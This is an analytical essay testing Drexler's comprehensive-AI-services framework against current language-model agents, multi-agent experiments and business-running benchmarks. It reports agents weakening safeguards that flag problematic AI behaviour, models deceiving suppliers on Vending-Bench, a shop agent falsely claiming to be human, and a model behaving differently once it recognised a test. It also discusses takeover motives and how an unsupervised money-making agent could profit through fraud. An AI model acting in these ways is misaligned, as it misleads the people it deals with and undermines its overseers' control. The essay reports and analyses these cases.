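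Such results give developers a reason to build the coordinating service that worried Ngo, but they do not show that a central coordinator is necessary. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's separate agents stricter instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on what they heard, the success rate for Opus 5 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for its coordinator. When agents shared a computing budget, adding a team leader told to rank jobs by value let them beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in the largest groups.

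The coordinators had limited jobs, such as allocating one night's computing or handling one morning's calls to a clinic. They needed to see everyone's requests and decide which mattered most, but they did not need a goal that lasted into the next day. Ngo worried about coordinators that carry out complex plans over very long periods, and neither study tested one.

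## Where do today's AI agents fall?

The agents in those teams were large language models that a program ran in a loop, as are most AI agents that companies have sold since 2025. Drexler wrote his report before such agents existed. Their place in his framework depends more on the system people build around the model than on the model itself.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model by itself takes in some text, produces more text and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by writing a program that calls it again and again. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent why the website rejects some payments:

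1. The program sends the model the owner's instruction and a list of tools, such as opening files and running tests.
2. The model replies with a request to use one of them, perhaps to open the log of failed payments.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the request and its result to the text.
4. The program sends the longer text back to the model, which replies with its next request.
5. The loop stops when the model replies with an answer instead of a request, or when the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

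If *x* is the text at a given step, *M* is the model, *a* is its reply and *o* is whatever the tool returns, the loop repeats two lines:

aₜ = M(xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + aₜ + oₜ

The plus signs join pieces of text. *M* stays the same, but the agent can still learn, as the slot-machine player did, because the model reads what has happened so far at each step. After the job, the program can throw the text away. Some agents also keep notes in a file, which the program adds to the first text of the next session, so what they learn can outlast the job.

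Whether an agent is bounded depends on its instruction and the program that runs it, as well as on the model. The instruction defines success, and the program determines when the agent stops. An owner can turn a bounded agent into an open-ended one without retraining the model, for example by changing the instruction to "keep sales growing" and removing the limits. Training can also add unintended aims, such as reward-seeking.

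### One model for many kinds of task

Drexler predicted in his report that an efficient translation program would be unable to plan a vehicle's path. A single general-purpose model now translates letters, suggests routes and writes software. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post from more than four years after the report, describes its author's impression that Drexler expected developers to train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. The post allows that he may not have meant to give that impression, but argues that he neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many jobs.

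Drexler was right that unneeded ability uses memory and computation every time a model runs. But a developer who trains one model for many uses pays for the training only once. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) adds that specialising takes expertise as well as computing power. To build a good model of heart disease, somebody has to choose the data and judge the results. Cardiologists can do that but rarely know how to train models, and the people who do mostly work at AI companies. Training one model on everything avoided this problem and turned out to be "unexpectedly powerful". Drexler admits that in 2019 he had "no idea of the potential strength and generality" of language models.

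Drexler had already revised some of his arguments in 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, when he reviewed the report section by section. He granted that one system can have very broad abilities, which considerably weakens his argument that combining them would make an agent too complicated. He also thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. But he kept the framework because developers still adapt a general model to a particular job with further training and prompts, and general ability makes this easier.

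Drexler's forecast was wrong about the components but did better on the services. A client who wants a page translated still gets a translation, even though the model can do other things. Drexler expected a translator to know a great deal about the world, but he also expected the pressure for efficiency to leave out abilities that did not help it translate. A general-purpose model retains those abilities while it translates, so their absence no longer contributes to safety. The model stays on task because of its instructions, its training and the tools it lacks, and people can get any of these wrong.

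Drexler still expects specialised models to spread, with general ones directing them, and his main reason is cost. The computation needed to train a language model grows roughly with its number of parameters *N* times the amount of training text *D*. Developers get the best results by increasing *D* in proportion to *N*, so

cost ∝ N × D ∝ N²

The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters would therefore train 100 models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion. The 10,000 small models would have 50 trillion parameters in total, a hundred times as many as the large one. This total overstates the gain, because each small model has to learn the language and much general knowledge before it can specialize, so the collection stores that shared knowledge 10,000 times.

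Drexler's example is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model uses 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Only some of the packages contain trained models, so Biomni better supports the claim that general models will use specialised software than the claim that they will delegate their work to specialised AI.

Developers can divide work without using different models. In a 2023 essay on "open agencies", Drexler separates the roles of planning, making strategic decisions, carrying out tasks and auditing. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that large, capable models could fill any or all of these roles. But if copies of one model fill them all, the agency loses the diversity that his 2019 report relied on, and the copies may all miss the same mistake.

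An agent that gives parts of its job to copies of itself divides the work, but each copy has all of the agent's abilities. Drexler's argument about inspection applies to such an agent, since each request to a copy leaves a record. His argument that a unified agent would be harder to build hardly applies, because the developers already have the general model.

### Long tasks with an end

Companies now give agents jobs that would take a person most of a working day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish research tasks at the company without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35% (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

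OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not explain the whole rise. Success rates also differed more between kinds of work than from one task length to the next. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

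A long task can still have a bounded goal. A person might need eight hours to find the fault in a training program, but the task is done once the program works. Even monitoring a training run ends when the run does. In some tests, agents now work for twelve hours or more on problems that would take a human expert over a week, but those problems still have solutions.

Task length still affects whether gaining resources is worthwhile for an agent. But the hours in OpenAI's figures are a poor guide to this, because they measure how long a person would take, while the threshold for it being worthwhile depends on how many steps the agent takes.

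These figures fit Drexler's expectation that people would hand over work as bounded tasks. People evidently value this work highly. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. But OpenAI can calculate a completion rate only for tasks that can be completed. A standing instruction to keep improving a model would never count as finished, so the rate doesn't measure how often people give agents such instructions.

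The effects of a task can also outlast it. In an October 20 incident report mentioned by EconoTimes, OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Such a change can remain after the agent's session ends, even if the agent had no further use for it.

### Do the models have goals of their own?

A language model does nothing between calls. It doesn't wait for the next task or look for one. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, uses the term "responsive agency" for this pattern, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He argues that it is what AI development produces by default:

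1. Evolution selected whole organisms, and those that failed to survive left no descendants. Every animal's intelligence therefore developed in the service of survival and reproduction.
2. AI developers select parameters, designs, training methods and data according to how well the resulting system performs its tasks.
3. The system's own survival is not one of the things they select for.
4. So a capable AI system need not have a basic drive to survive, even though every capable animal does.

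Drexler thinks AI development is more like the breeding of domestic animals than evolution in the wild. Farmers bred cattle to be docile and productive, which made them worse at living without people. If developers select AI systems for pleasing people in the same way, he expects the main danger to come from systems that please people too well. Social media algorithms already do harm by maximising engagement, as their owners intended.

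The essay's title is stronger than its argument. In a footnote, Drexler lists several ways a system could come to pursue goals or protect itself, including reinforcement learning in an environment, training on human behaviour, designs that maintain a goal, and economic pressure on AI-run companies. He calls this "contingent agency". In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he jokes that the earlier title "drops important qualifiers, of course". He accepts there that a system which persistently pursued unbounded goals would favour gaining resources and preserving itself, and denies only that high capability brings such goals with it.

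The argument shows that intelligence can exist without a drive to survive. It is less informative about present systems, because its exceptions cover so much ordinary practice. All the leading language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want money, power and a longer life, and developers train many of these models further with reinforcement learning on tasks that require action. Drexler answers that developers can deal with a contingent risk through training, design and rules, whereas a basic drive would be much harder to counter. This is a reason for hope, but the outcome depends on what developers do.

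*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a post on LessWrong, takes the opposing view. It argues that a system which is good at long tasks must keep returning to its target when things go wrong, and that this is much of what wanting looks like from the outside. If an agent finds a second supplier when the first goes bankrupt, then tries a third when the second overcharges, it is natural to say that the agent wants the goods.

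In the post's discussion, one participant agreed that language models have no preferences that stay coherent over time unless someone connects them to a prompt and a program designed to produce such preferences. Drexler made a similar point in 2023, writing that a language model can play a system with bounded goals or one that plans to conquer the world, and can in effect become whichever one the prompt calls for.

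Both sides accept that a model in the right program can pursue a goal persistently, and neither thinks it does so when nobody is running it. They disagree about whether training on longer and longer tasks will make models persistent in ways that people cannot confine to the task. Skill at long tasks is not enough to settle this, because an agent could search persistently for a supplier and still drop that goal once the order arrived.

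### Agents that run a business

Some developers have deliberately given models goals with no natural end, usually making money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on practical work. In a post of the same name, Willison quotes part of the instruction, which told the model that it owned a vending machine and that its task was "to generate profits from it". The quoted part warns of bankruptcy and excessive orders but sets no closing date or profit target. Claudius could search the web, write notes, talk to customers on the office's messaging system and set prices.

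Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a vending machine for one simulated year. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, bargain with them by email and deal with complaints. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year, so more money is always better, but the task has a fixed end.

In the newest of these experiments, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first round, which began on November 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email. Its model could start further agents to help, but no human could help.

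These agents and OpenAI's coding agents differ in what would end their work and in whether any result would be good enough:

| Agent | What ends the work | Is any result enough? | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding agent on a delegated task** | An answer, or a limit on time or money | Yes, a working solution | One model, sometimes with helpers |
| **Vending-Bench 2** | The end of the simulated year | No | One model with tools |
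| **Make Me a Million-Bench** | The end of the 77 hours | No | One model, with helpers if it starts them |
| **Project Vend** | Anthropic's decision to close the shop | No | One shopkeeper, in the first phase |

Only Project Vend clearly belongs in the open-ended row of the earlier table. The two benchmarks have a deadline but no maximum, like the trader's program that makes as much money as it can before the market closes. Investments still have a lot of time to pay off within a year, but very little within 77 hours.

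Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but at first it lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". By December 2025, better models and tools had made the shop profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, though customers could still manipulate Claudius and it still ran into legal trouble.

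Models did much better in the simulation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came first with an average final balance of $15,515, about 31 times its starting balance. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. The three newer models did not collude when they ran machines at the same location, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

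All fifteen real businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business. It spent only $65 on advertising for each and made no sales. Other businesses found a few customers but lost more. One that sold funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503. A model that had left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten every competitor, so the ranking mostly rewarded caution. Caution is reasonable for a business that runs for only three days, so the ranking is little evidence of what the same models would do with a year.

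### Keeping a goal and pursuing it well

Vending-Bench 2 shows that a current model can keep working towards one assigned objective through a long series of decisions. The objective persists because the program keeps it in the text that the model reads. Like the text file in the money-making loop, it is a persistent goal of the whole system. Someone who changed the instruction halfway through the year could presumably get the same model to pursue a different goal.

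Nobody assigned Grok its written policy. The model worked out a dishonest way to save money and recorded it as a rule. Memory can therefore preserve an agent's methods along with its task, and a developer who checks only the original instruction would miss those methods. People can read and delete a written policy, which is harder to do with a habit that training has put into the parameters.

Researchers use "goal drift" for the opposite problem, in which an agent gradually moves away from the goal it was given. Claudius looks like an example. It was told to make a profit, but its customers drew it towards pleasing them, as one would expect from Drexler's comparison with domestic animals. However, it may have been trying to make a profit throughout and doing it badly. Showing it the expected loss before each sale would help to distinguish these explanations. An agent that had only miscalculated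 should raise the price, while one that had come to put the customer first might sell anyway.

A final balance doesn't show that distinction, and a low one may have yet another cause. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 finished only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The model had recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It was partly right, since the description of the test does mention dishonest suppliers and sudden demands for refunds. But it placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and it bargained weakly.

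Fable's result is poor evidence that the model had lost track of its goal, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may trade timidly for other reasons. That suspicion also makes good behaviour on such tests harder to interpret, since a model that trades differently when it suspects a simulation may not show the same restraint in a real shop.

None of these experiments is a good test for Bostrom's instrumental subgoals, either. An agent told to make money gains resources because that is its task, so a growing balance isn't evidence that it would seek resources for some other purpose. Survival would be easier to separate from the task. Anthropic could tell a profitable Claudius that the shop will close on Friday, offer it a way to prevent the closure, and compare its choice with that of an agent told from the start that its task would end on Friday.

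## Is "little value beyond services" weaker than it sounds?

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran their shopkeeping agents as experiments, so those projects don't show whether an ordinary client would gain anything from an agent with an open-ended goal. Drexler's claims about the value of AGI agents vary in strength. The title of his section 12, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", sounds like a flat denial, but in the summary beneath it he says only that the practical incentives to build such agents appear "surprisingly weak". In section 13 he comes close to making the claim true by definition, and in section 14 he writes of the agents' "relatively low marginal instrumental value". Some of these claims are hard to deny mainly because they have so little content.

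### Comprehensive by definition

According to section 13 of Drexler's report, the "C" in CAIS is "effectively equivalent" to the "G" in AGI. So anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide services beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as infeasible or incoherent.

Taken alone, this definition would make the claim true but uninteresting. If a complete library is defined as one that holds every book, then no private collection has a book the library lacks, but we learn nothing about private collections. Drexler almost certainly meant more than this, since he spends much of sections 11 to 13 on efficiency, testing and control, and a claim that is true by definition needs no such support.

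The definition also guarantees only the scope of the services. In section 12, Drexler writes that quality and reliability matter in practice too, as do the time, cost and human effort needed to acquire a service. A comprehensive pool and an AGI agent might both be able to design a bridge, even if the agent's design was better or the pool took three times as long.

The definition also doesn't show that a comprehensive pool of services is possible. In a passage of his book quoted in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Bostrom thought it infeasible to create special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, because there are so many tasks and some would change before the project was complete. Drexler's answer is a service that develops new services, so people wouldn't have to write all the software in advance. Whether that answer works depends on his argument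 about automated research, not on the meaning of "comprehensive".

### Useful agents already count as services

Drexler ends section 13 by placing "agent-services" that are artificial, intelligent and general within the scope of comprehensive services. If a purchasing agent negotiates with suppliers for a week and saves its client £20,000, that saving therefore counts as value from services. The value of an AGI agent beyond services is only what it would add by changing itself, by holding every ability in one system, or by pursuing an open-ended goal.

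The commercial success of agents therefore doesn't count against Drexler's view. OpenAI's researchers value their coding agents very highly, but they give those agents tasks that have an end.

But if Drexler's defenders called every agent a service as soon as it proved useful, no discovery could count against the claim. They have to say in advance what would disqualify an agent as a service. An open-ended goal is the obvious candidate, because Drexler's account of risk depends most on that property.

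### Value at the margin

The marginal value of a thing is what it adds to what someone already has. A well adds little for a household that has mains water, even though other households may depend on one completely. Drexler's claim of little value is about a world that already has, or could readily have, comprehensive services. He writes in section 11 that self-improving AGI systems would be compelling "only if there were no comparable or superior alternatives".

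The services of 2026 are far from comprehensive, so an AGI agent could be worth a great deal today without refuting Drexler's claim. The claim also depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. Shah said that if researchers found one learning algorithm good enough for everything, comprehensive services would no longer come before AGI agents. He predicted that someone would then build such an agent, because it could bring economic benefits that services had not already provided.

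Drexler replies in section 11 that even in the usual takeover story, a system becomes good at improving AI before it becomes good at everything else, including seizing power. At that point its developers, who already know how to train and use weaker versions, could use it to produce services. This shows that developers could build services first, but not that they would choose to, and the claim about marginal value applies only after they have done so.

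### Weak incentives are not a forecast

Drexler's claim that AGI agents would add little value beyond services is about what a sensible buyer would gain from them, not whether anyone will build them. He expects that someone will, unless others prevent it. In his 2023 review he repeated that their development seemed likely, and listed "bragging rights" among the bad reasons for pursuing them.

Dai suggested a motive that is harder to dismiss. Many people might want to build an AGI agent if doing so before others had prepared their defences would let them take over the world. Shah guessed that Drexler would deny that an agent could do this, because it would not be much more capable than the services around it. Dai answered that, in that case, Drexler would not have needed to discuss defences against AGI agents at such length.

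Dai's answer is not decisive, because the security services Drexler describes in section 32 would work regardless of what "unaligned or hostile actors" want, whether those actors are human or artificial. But Dai was right that an agent's value to someone seeking power depends on everyone else's defences. The same agent could be nearly worthless in a well-defended world but extremely valuable a year earlier, before those defences were in place.

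### What the word "service" has to do

The claim also changes with the meaning of "service", which Drexler sometimes uses for any task that a system performs for a client and sometimes only for bounded tasks. Much of the framework's appeal comes from an argument like this:

1. A comprehensive pool of services can do whatever a client wants done.
2. Services have bounded tasks, so they avoid the main danger of AGI agents.
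3. So a client can have anything done without the main danger of AGI agents.

If a service is any task done for a client, line 1 is secure but line 2 is false, since a client may ask an AI to make as much money as possible. If a service must also be bounded, line 2 is far more plausible, but line 1 is open to doubt. The argument gets comprehensiveness from the wide meaning and safety from the narrow one, but its conclusion follows only if "service" means the same thing in both lines.

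On the wide meaning of "services", "little value beyond services" is almost trivial. The only agents that don't count as services are those that work for nobody, and these unsurprisingly have little to offer clients.

Drexler can still defend the argument on the narrow meaning, because he supplies the missing premise in section 19, where he writes that essentially all practical tasks are bounded or can be. But if a large project is done as a series of bounded tasks, someone has to fit the results together. The substantial claim is therefore that developers can combine bounded services without the result being much worse or more expensive than a unified agent's. This is a claim about engineering and economics, and it could be false.

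### Calculating marginal value

Let *A* be the value of what a unified agent produces for a client, after running costs. Let *S* be the value of what the combined services would produce if work passed between them perfectly, and let *H* be the cost of the hand-offs, including lost information, delay and checking. The agent's marginal value is

M = A − (S − H)

Suppose a company wants a new pump. A unified agent would produce a design worth £100,000. Four specialised services, for research, design, testing and documentation, would produce one worth £104,000 if nothing were lost between them. There are three hand-offs, and each costs £2,000, so

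M = 100,000 − (104,000 − 6,000) = £2,000

The agent is slightly better. If clearer specifications halve the cost of each hand-off, M becomes −£1,000 and the company should use the services. The two options are equally good when the three hand-offs cost £4,000 in total, or about £1,333 each. If the company instead divides the same work among nine services, with eight hand-offs at £2,000 each and no further gain from specialisation, M rises to £12,000.

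The baseline matters more than any of these changes. If the company had no AI services and its own staff could produce only a design worth £40,000, the same agent would add £60,000.

The calculation can also include Drexler's arguments about safety. Suppose the unified agent has a 1% chance of making a £500,000 mistake that a separate testing service would have caught. The expected loss is £5,000, which turns the agent's £2,000 advantage into a £3,000 disadvantage. This works only if the company would bear the loss, because it has much less reason to count a loss that would fall on somebody else.

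### Does end-to-end training win?

Shah expected *A* to be larger than *S* for most tasks in the long run. He concluded from deep learning that systems trained end to end work better than structured ones wherever such training is possible. End-to-end systems had overtaken structured ones in computer vision and language processing, and he thought the same was happening in robotics. Structured systems need less computing power, so he expected services to arrive first and unified agents to outperform them later.

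Two years later, Shah stated the view more precisely. For each task, there is some level of data, computing power and model size at which an end-to-end system starts to do better than a structured one, at least on cases like those in its training. Below that level, the structured system usually does better, and the level is higher for harder tasks. As all three resources grow, end-to-end systems take over one task after another, while people start using structured systems for still harder tasks. Shah expected this to continue until AI was a little past human level, and made no prediction beyond that.

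On this picture, services always keep some work during that period, but which work they keep changes often. Shah also conceded that structured systems would cope better with situations unlike those in training, so a client who cares about rare disasters might prefer one even after the end-to-end system performs better on average.

Drexler replies in section 13 that putting a complex process in a box gives "only the illusion of simplicity". If a unified agent can combine chemistry with planning, it has some internal mechanism for doing so, and developers could presumably use the same mechanism to connect separate chemistry and planning services. In emails that Shah posted, Drexler added that services could exchange lists of numbers instead of words, and that developers could jointly train services that often work together. He expected few direct links between subjects as different as organic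 synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek.

Shah thought the links only looked sparse because human minds are limited, but he didn't know how to argue the point further. Another commenter suggested testing this by connecting the internal layers of two networks, perhaps one that plays a Mario game and one that translates Greek, and seeing whether training makes the connections strong. If it did, each network would be using something from the other.

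Shah's better objection was to Drexler's remedy. Services that exchange unreadable numbers might match a unified agent's performance, but they would lose much of the transparency that made them attractive.

Drexler doubted that one objective could train a single system to do very different tasks well. Language models have partly answered that doubt, because predicting text teaches them many skills. Their success shows that one network can learn both Greek and chemistry without the trouble he expected, though it doesn't prove that knowing Greek makes a model better at chemistry.

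### Ngo's dilemma

Ngo summed up his objections as a dilemma. If each service is powerful, it is hard to make sure each one is safe. If each is weak, it is hard to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Suppose a company wants to develop a new medicine. It could give the whole project to one service, with hardly any hand-offs, but that service would have to plan years ahead, control a large budget and have detailed knowledge of poisons. Or the company could split the project among five hundred services, each with a small job such as predicting whether a molecule will dissolve, but it would then have to manage thousands of hand-offs.

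Drexler replies that a service can be very powerful at its task without being dangerous, as his translator example is meant to show. He also replies that weak services may become easier to combine, because AI can improve coordination too.

Drexler also uses medical research as an example, in section 28. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of it as one task for a generic system to learn, because even one new treatment draws on many separate fields. He would instead divide the work among capable services, including one that compares competing proposals, and use AI tools to direct human overseers to what matters. He concludes that giving the whole job to an AGI agent has "no clear technical advantages".

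This describes a middle course but doesn't show how well it would perform. The service that compares proposals would need to understand most of the project, so it might be nearly as hard to make safe as the single service. Ngo's dilemma doesn't prove that the middle course fails, but it is a reason to expect that gaining safety by using smaller services will usually reduce performance. The size of that reduction is the *H* in the calculation.

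### Why tools might become agents

Branwen's essay challenges a different proposal, to build only "tool AIs". A tool AI provides information, such as a driving route, and a person decides whether to act on it. An agent AI acts by itself. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and more intelligent.

His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule for how much faster a whole process gets when part of it speeds up. Suppose an AI takes 9 seconds to find a trade and a person takes 1 second to approve it. Removing the person makes the process about 1.1 times as fast. If a better AI needs only 1 second, removing the person doubles the speed, and if it needs a tenth of a second, the process becomes 11 times as fast. As the AI gets faster, the same 1-second check slows the process by a larger factor.

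The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the program and helped by choosing among its suggestions. By about 2007, according to Branwen, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the other side's program could exploit, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

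The argument about intelligence is less familiar. A system can learn better if it chooses which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to try next, and all of these are actions. AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves in human games, and then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Branwen also offers a short general proof. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so every option open to a tool is open to an agent as well:

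best result available to an agent ≥ best result available to a tool

The proof doesn't establish how large the difference is, and it could be zero. The proof also concerns the best available result, which training may not find. Branwen accepts that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

Most of this doesn't contradict Drexler's position. Drexler doesn't restrict AI to giving advice, although Branwen lists the 2019 report among his links as an argument that narrow tool AI will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Both writers cite the same research on using reinforcement learning to design neural networks, Branwen as evidence for agents and Drexler as an example of automated development. Both descriptions are accurate. The system acts when it tries out network designs, and its task ends when it has found a good one, as AlphaGo's does when a game is over.

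Branwen's proof can also support Drexler's position. A comprehensive pool contains bounded agents as well as tools, so the best result available from the pool is at least as good as the best from any one of those agents or tools. In the narrow sense of "service", the pool lacks only agents with open-ended goals, and the proof gives no reason to think that such goals improve the result for a client.

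The time that human checks take is a more serious problem for Drexler, because he wants people to guide AI in its more consequential uses. For medical research, where laws already require some oversight, Drexler answers that it "is not optional (it is part of the task)". A faster system without oversight would then be a different product, which a hospital could not lawfully use. One reviewer guessed that human checks might delay a cure for cancer by anything from hours to months, and expected most people to accept the delay. Drexler's reply works well for medicine, but less well for a business where no law requires a check and customers don't ask for one.

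### Experiments with one agent and with several

Researchers have begun to measure the overhead of hand-offs by giving the same task to one agent and to a team. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work. One arrangement used a single agent. In the other four, agents worked independently, reported to a coordinator, debated one another, or reported to a coordinator while also messaging each other directly. The researchers gave every arrangement the same tools and prompts, and matched the amount of computation.

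The last column below is the marginal value of keeping the work in one agent, with hand-off costs already included in the team's score:

| Task | Single agent | Best reported team | Single agent minus team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 34.9% | 63.1% | −28.2 points |
| **Office tasks** | 62.9% | 66.4% | −3.5 points |
| **Web research** | 31.8% | 34.7% | −2.9 points |
| **Command-line tasks** | 34.4% | 35.0% | −0.6 points |
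| **Software repairs** | 52.2% | 51.1% | +1.1 points |
| **Planning in Minecraft** | 56.8% | 34.6% | +22.2 points |

The table makes teams look better than they typically were, because it compares the single agent with whichever team did best. Across all tasks and all four kinds of team, the average change from using a team was −0.3%. The smallest differences are weak evidence, since the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks for each configuration.

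The two large differences are easier to explain. To analyse a company, one agent can study news about regulation while another reads the company's filings and a third assesses the effect on its operations. A coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent can make a wall in Minecraft in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and the messages among the agents used computation that the task needed.

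Coordination also required more tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many as a single agent to reach the same performance.

They also propose a rule of thumb: adding agents helps when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time, and hurts when it succeeds more often. This resembles Shah's prediction, since structure helps with tasks that are still hard and gets in the way once a single system can do them. If the rule is right, single agents will do better than teams on more tasks as models improve. But the study's averages fit the rule only loosely. The best team did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, where the single agent was already well above 45%, and teams with a coordinator did much worse on command-line tasks, where the single agent was below 45%.

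Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service. An AI model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company, and a single agent or a team of three had to solve the customer's problem while following a written policy. In the team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another used the company's database, and a third advised on policy. They ran about 7,950 simulated conversations with six models, and limited the team's output based on how much the single agent had needed.

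The team did worse than the single agent by a weighted average of 28 percentage points. It lost 12 of the 13 valid comparisons, each of which tested one model in one business, and tied the other. It lost by 13 and 22 points in the two comparisons where the 45% rule predicted it would win. When the researchers removed the limit on output, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team did not make measurably fewer wrongful changes to the database, although preventing such changes was the main reason to expect a team to help.

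Part of this result comes from one poor hand-off. Only the database agent was given the technical descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of the planning agent's orders for changes were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run it in the full experiment. A team without this flaw might have lost by less. The mistake is still informative, because a single agent has no hand-off in which the tool descriptions could be lost.

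Other research favours separate checking. Yang and Shi cite work in which a checker designed for such conversations added 6 to 12 percentage points to the share of airline tasks that an agent solved on all four attempts. This suggests that a separate service is worth adding, despite the hand-offs, when it has a clear job that the main agent does badly.

None of these experiments fully tests Drexler's claim. In both studies, the team members were general-purpose models with different instructions, so the teams had little of the benefit that Drexler expects from specialised training. In section 15, Drexler warns against picturing a structured system as a unified one cut into parts, because developers normally assemble components that already work. The Minecraft team is a clear case of dividing up a job that one agent could already do.

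The experiments compare ways of dividing work, and every task in them had an end. The single agent that made the wall pursued no goal beyond the wall. A client who prefers it to the team is still choosing within the framework, taking one bounded service over several. The client gives up the chance to inspect requests between separate systems and to replace one system without disturbing the others. If single agents keep outperforming teams, that weakens Drexler's case for dividing systems but not his claim that open-ended goals add little value.

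### An owner who only wants money

Critics have suggested that open-ended agents would add value because of long projects, competition or a limited supply of human instructions. A commenter on Drexler's 2023 review gave a simpler reason. The commenter accepted that services could do everything the productive economy needs, but argued that an individual who wants more money would find enormous value in an agent that earned it without limit and with little or no supervision. The commenter blamed an economy that rewards rent-seeking, or gaining wealth at other people's expense without producing any. Branwen had similarly argued that investors want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than good advice about shares.

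Drexler seems to have an easy reply. The owner could give an agent a budget and a one-month task, review the results, and order another month. If the agent earns £3,000 a month and the owner values the hour spent on each review at £50, an agent with no end date and no supervision would be worth only £50 a month more.

The reply assumes that both agents earn money in the same way. Suppose the unsupervised agent can make another £1,500 a month by posting false reviews and charging people for subscriptions they never ordered. An owner who read about these schemes would have to stop them or share the blame. The unsupervised agent is now worth £1,550 a month more to its owner than the other agent. If its victims lose £1,800, the net loss is £250. In Andon Labs' simulation, models deceived suppliers without instructions to cheat, so an owner might get such profits without asking for them.

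Leaving an agent unsupervised is also risky for its owner, because the agent can lose money and a court may not accept the owner's ignorance as an excuse. An owner who expects to pay for any damage the agent causes would probably find a monthly review worth the expense.

Drexler acknowledges such people. In section 14, he mentions the "possibility (or likelihood)" that humans will build money-maximisers, which he says present particularly difficult problems. In 2023 he expected the main threat to come from people who were irresponsible, malicious or hungry for power. But he also argues in section 12 that economic competition does not in itself call for AGI agents, and that argument is hard to maintain when an owner profits from not supervising an agent. Better bounded services would not remove this incentive, because the extra £1,500 comes from schemes that a supervising owner would have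 had to refuse.
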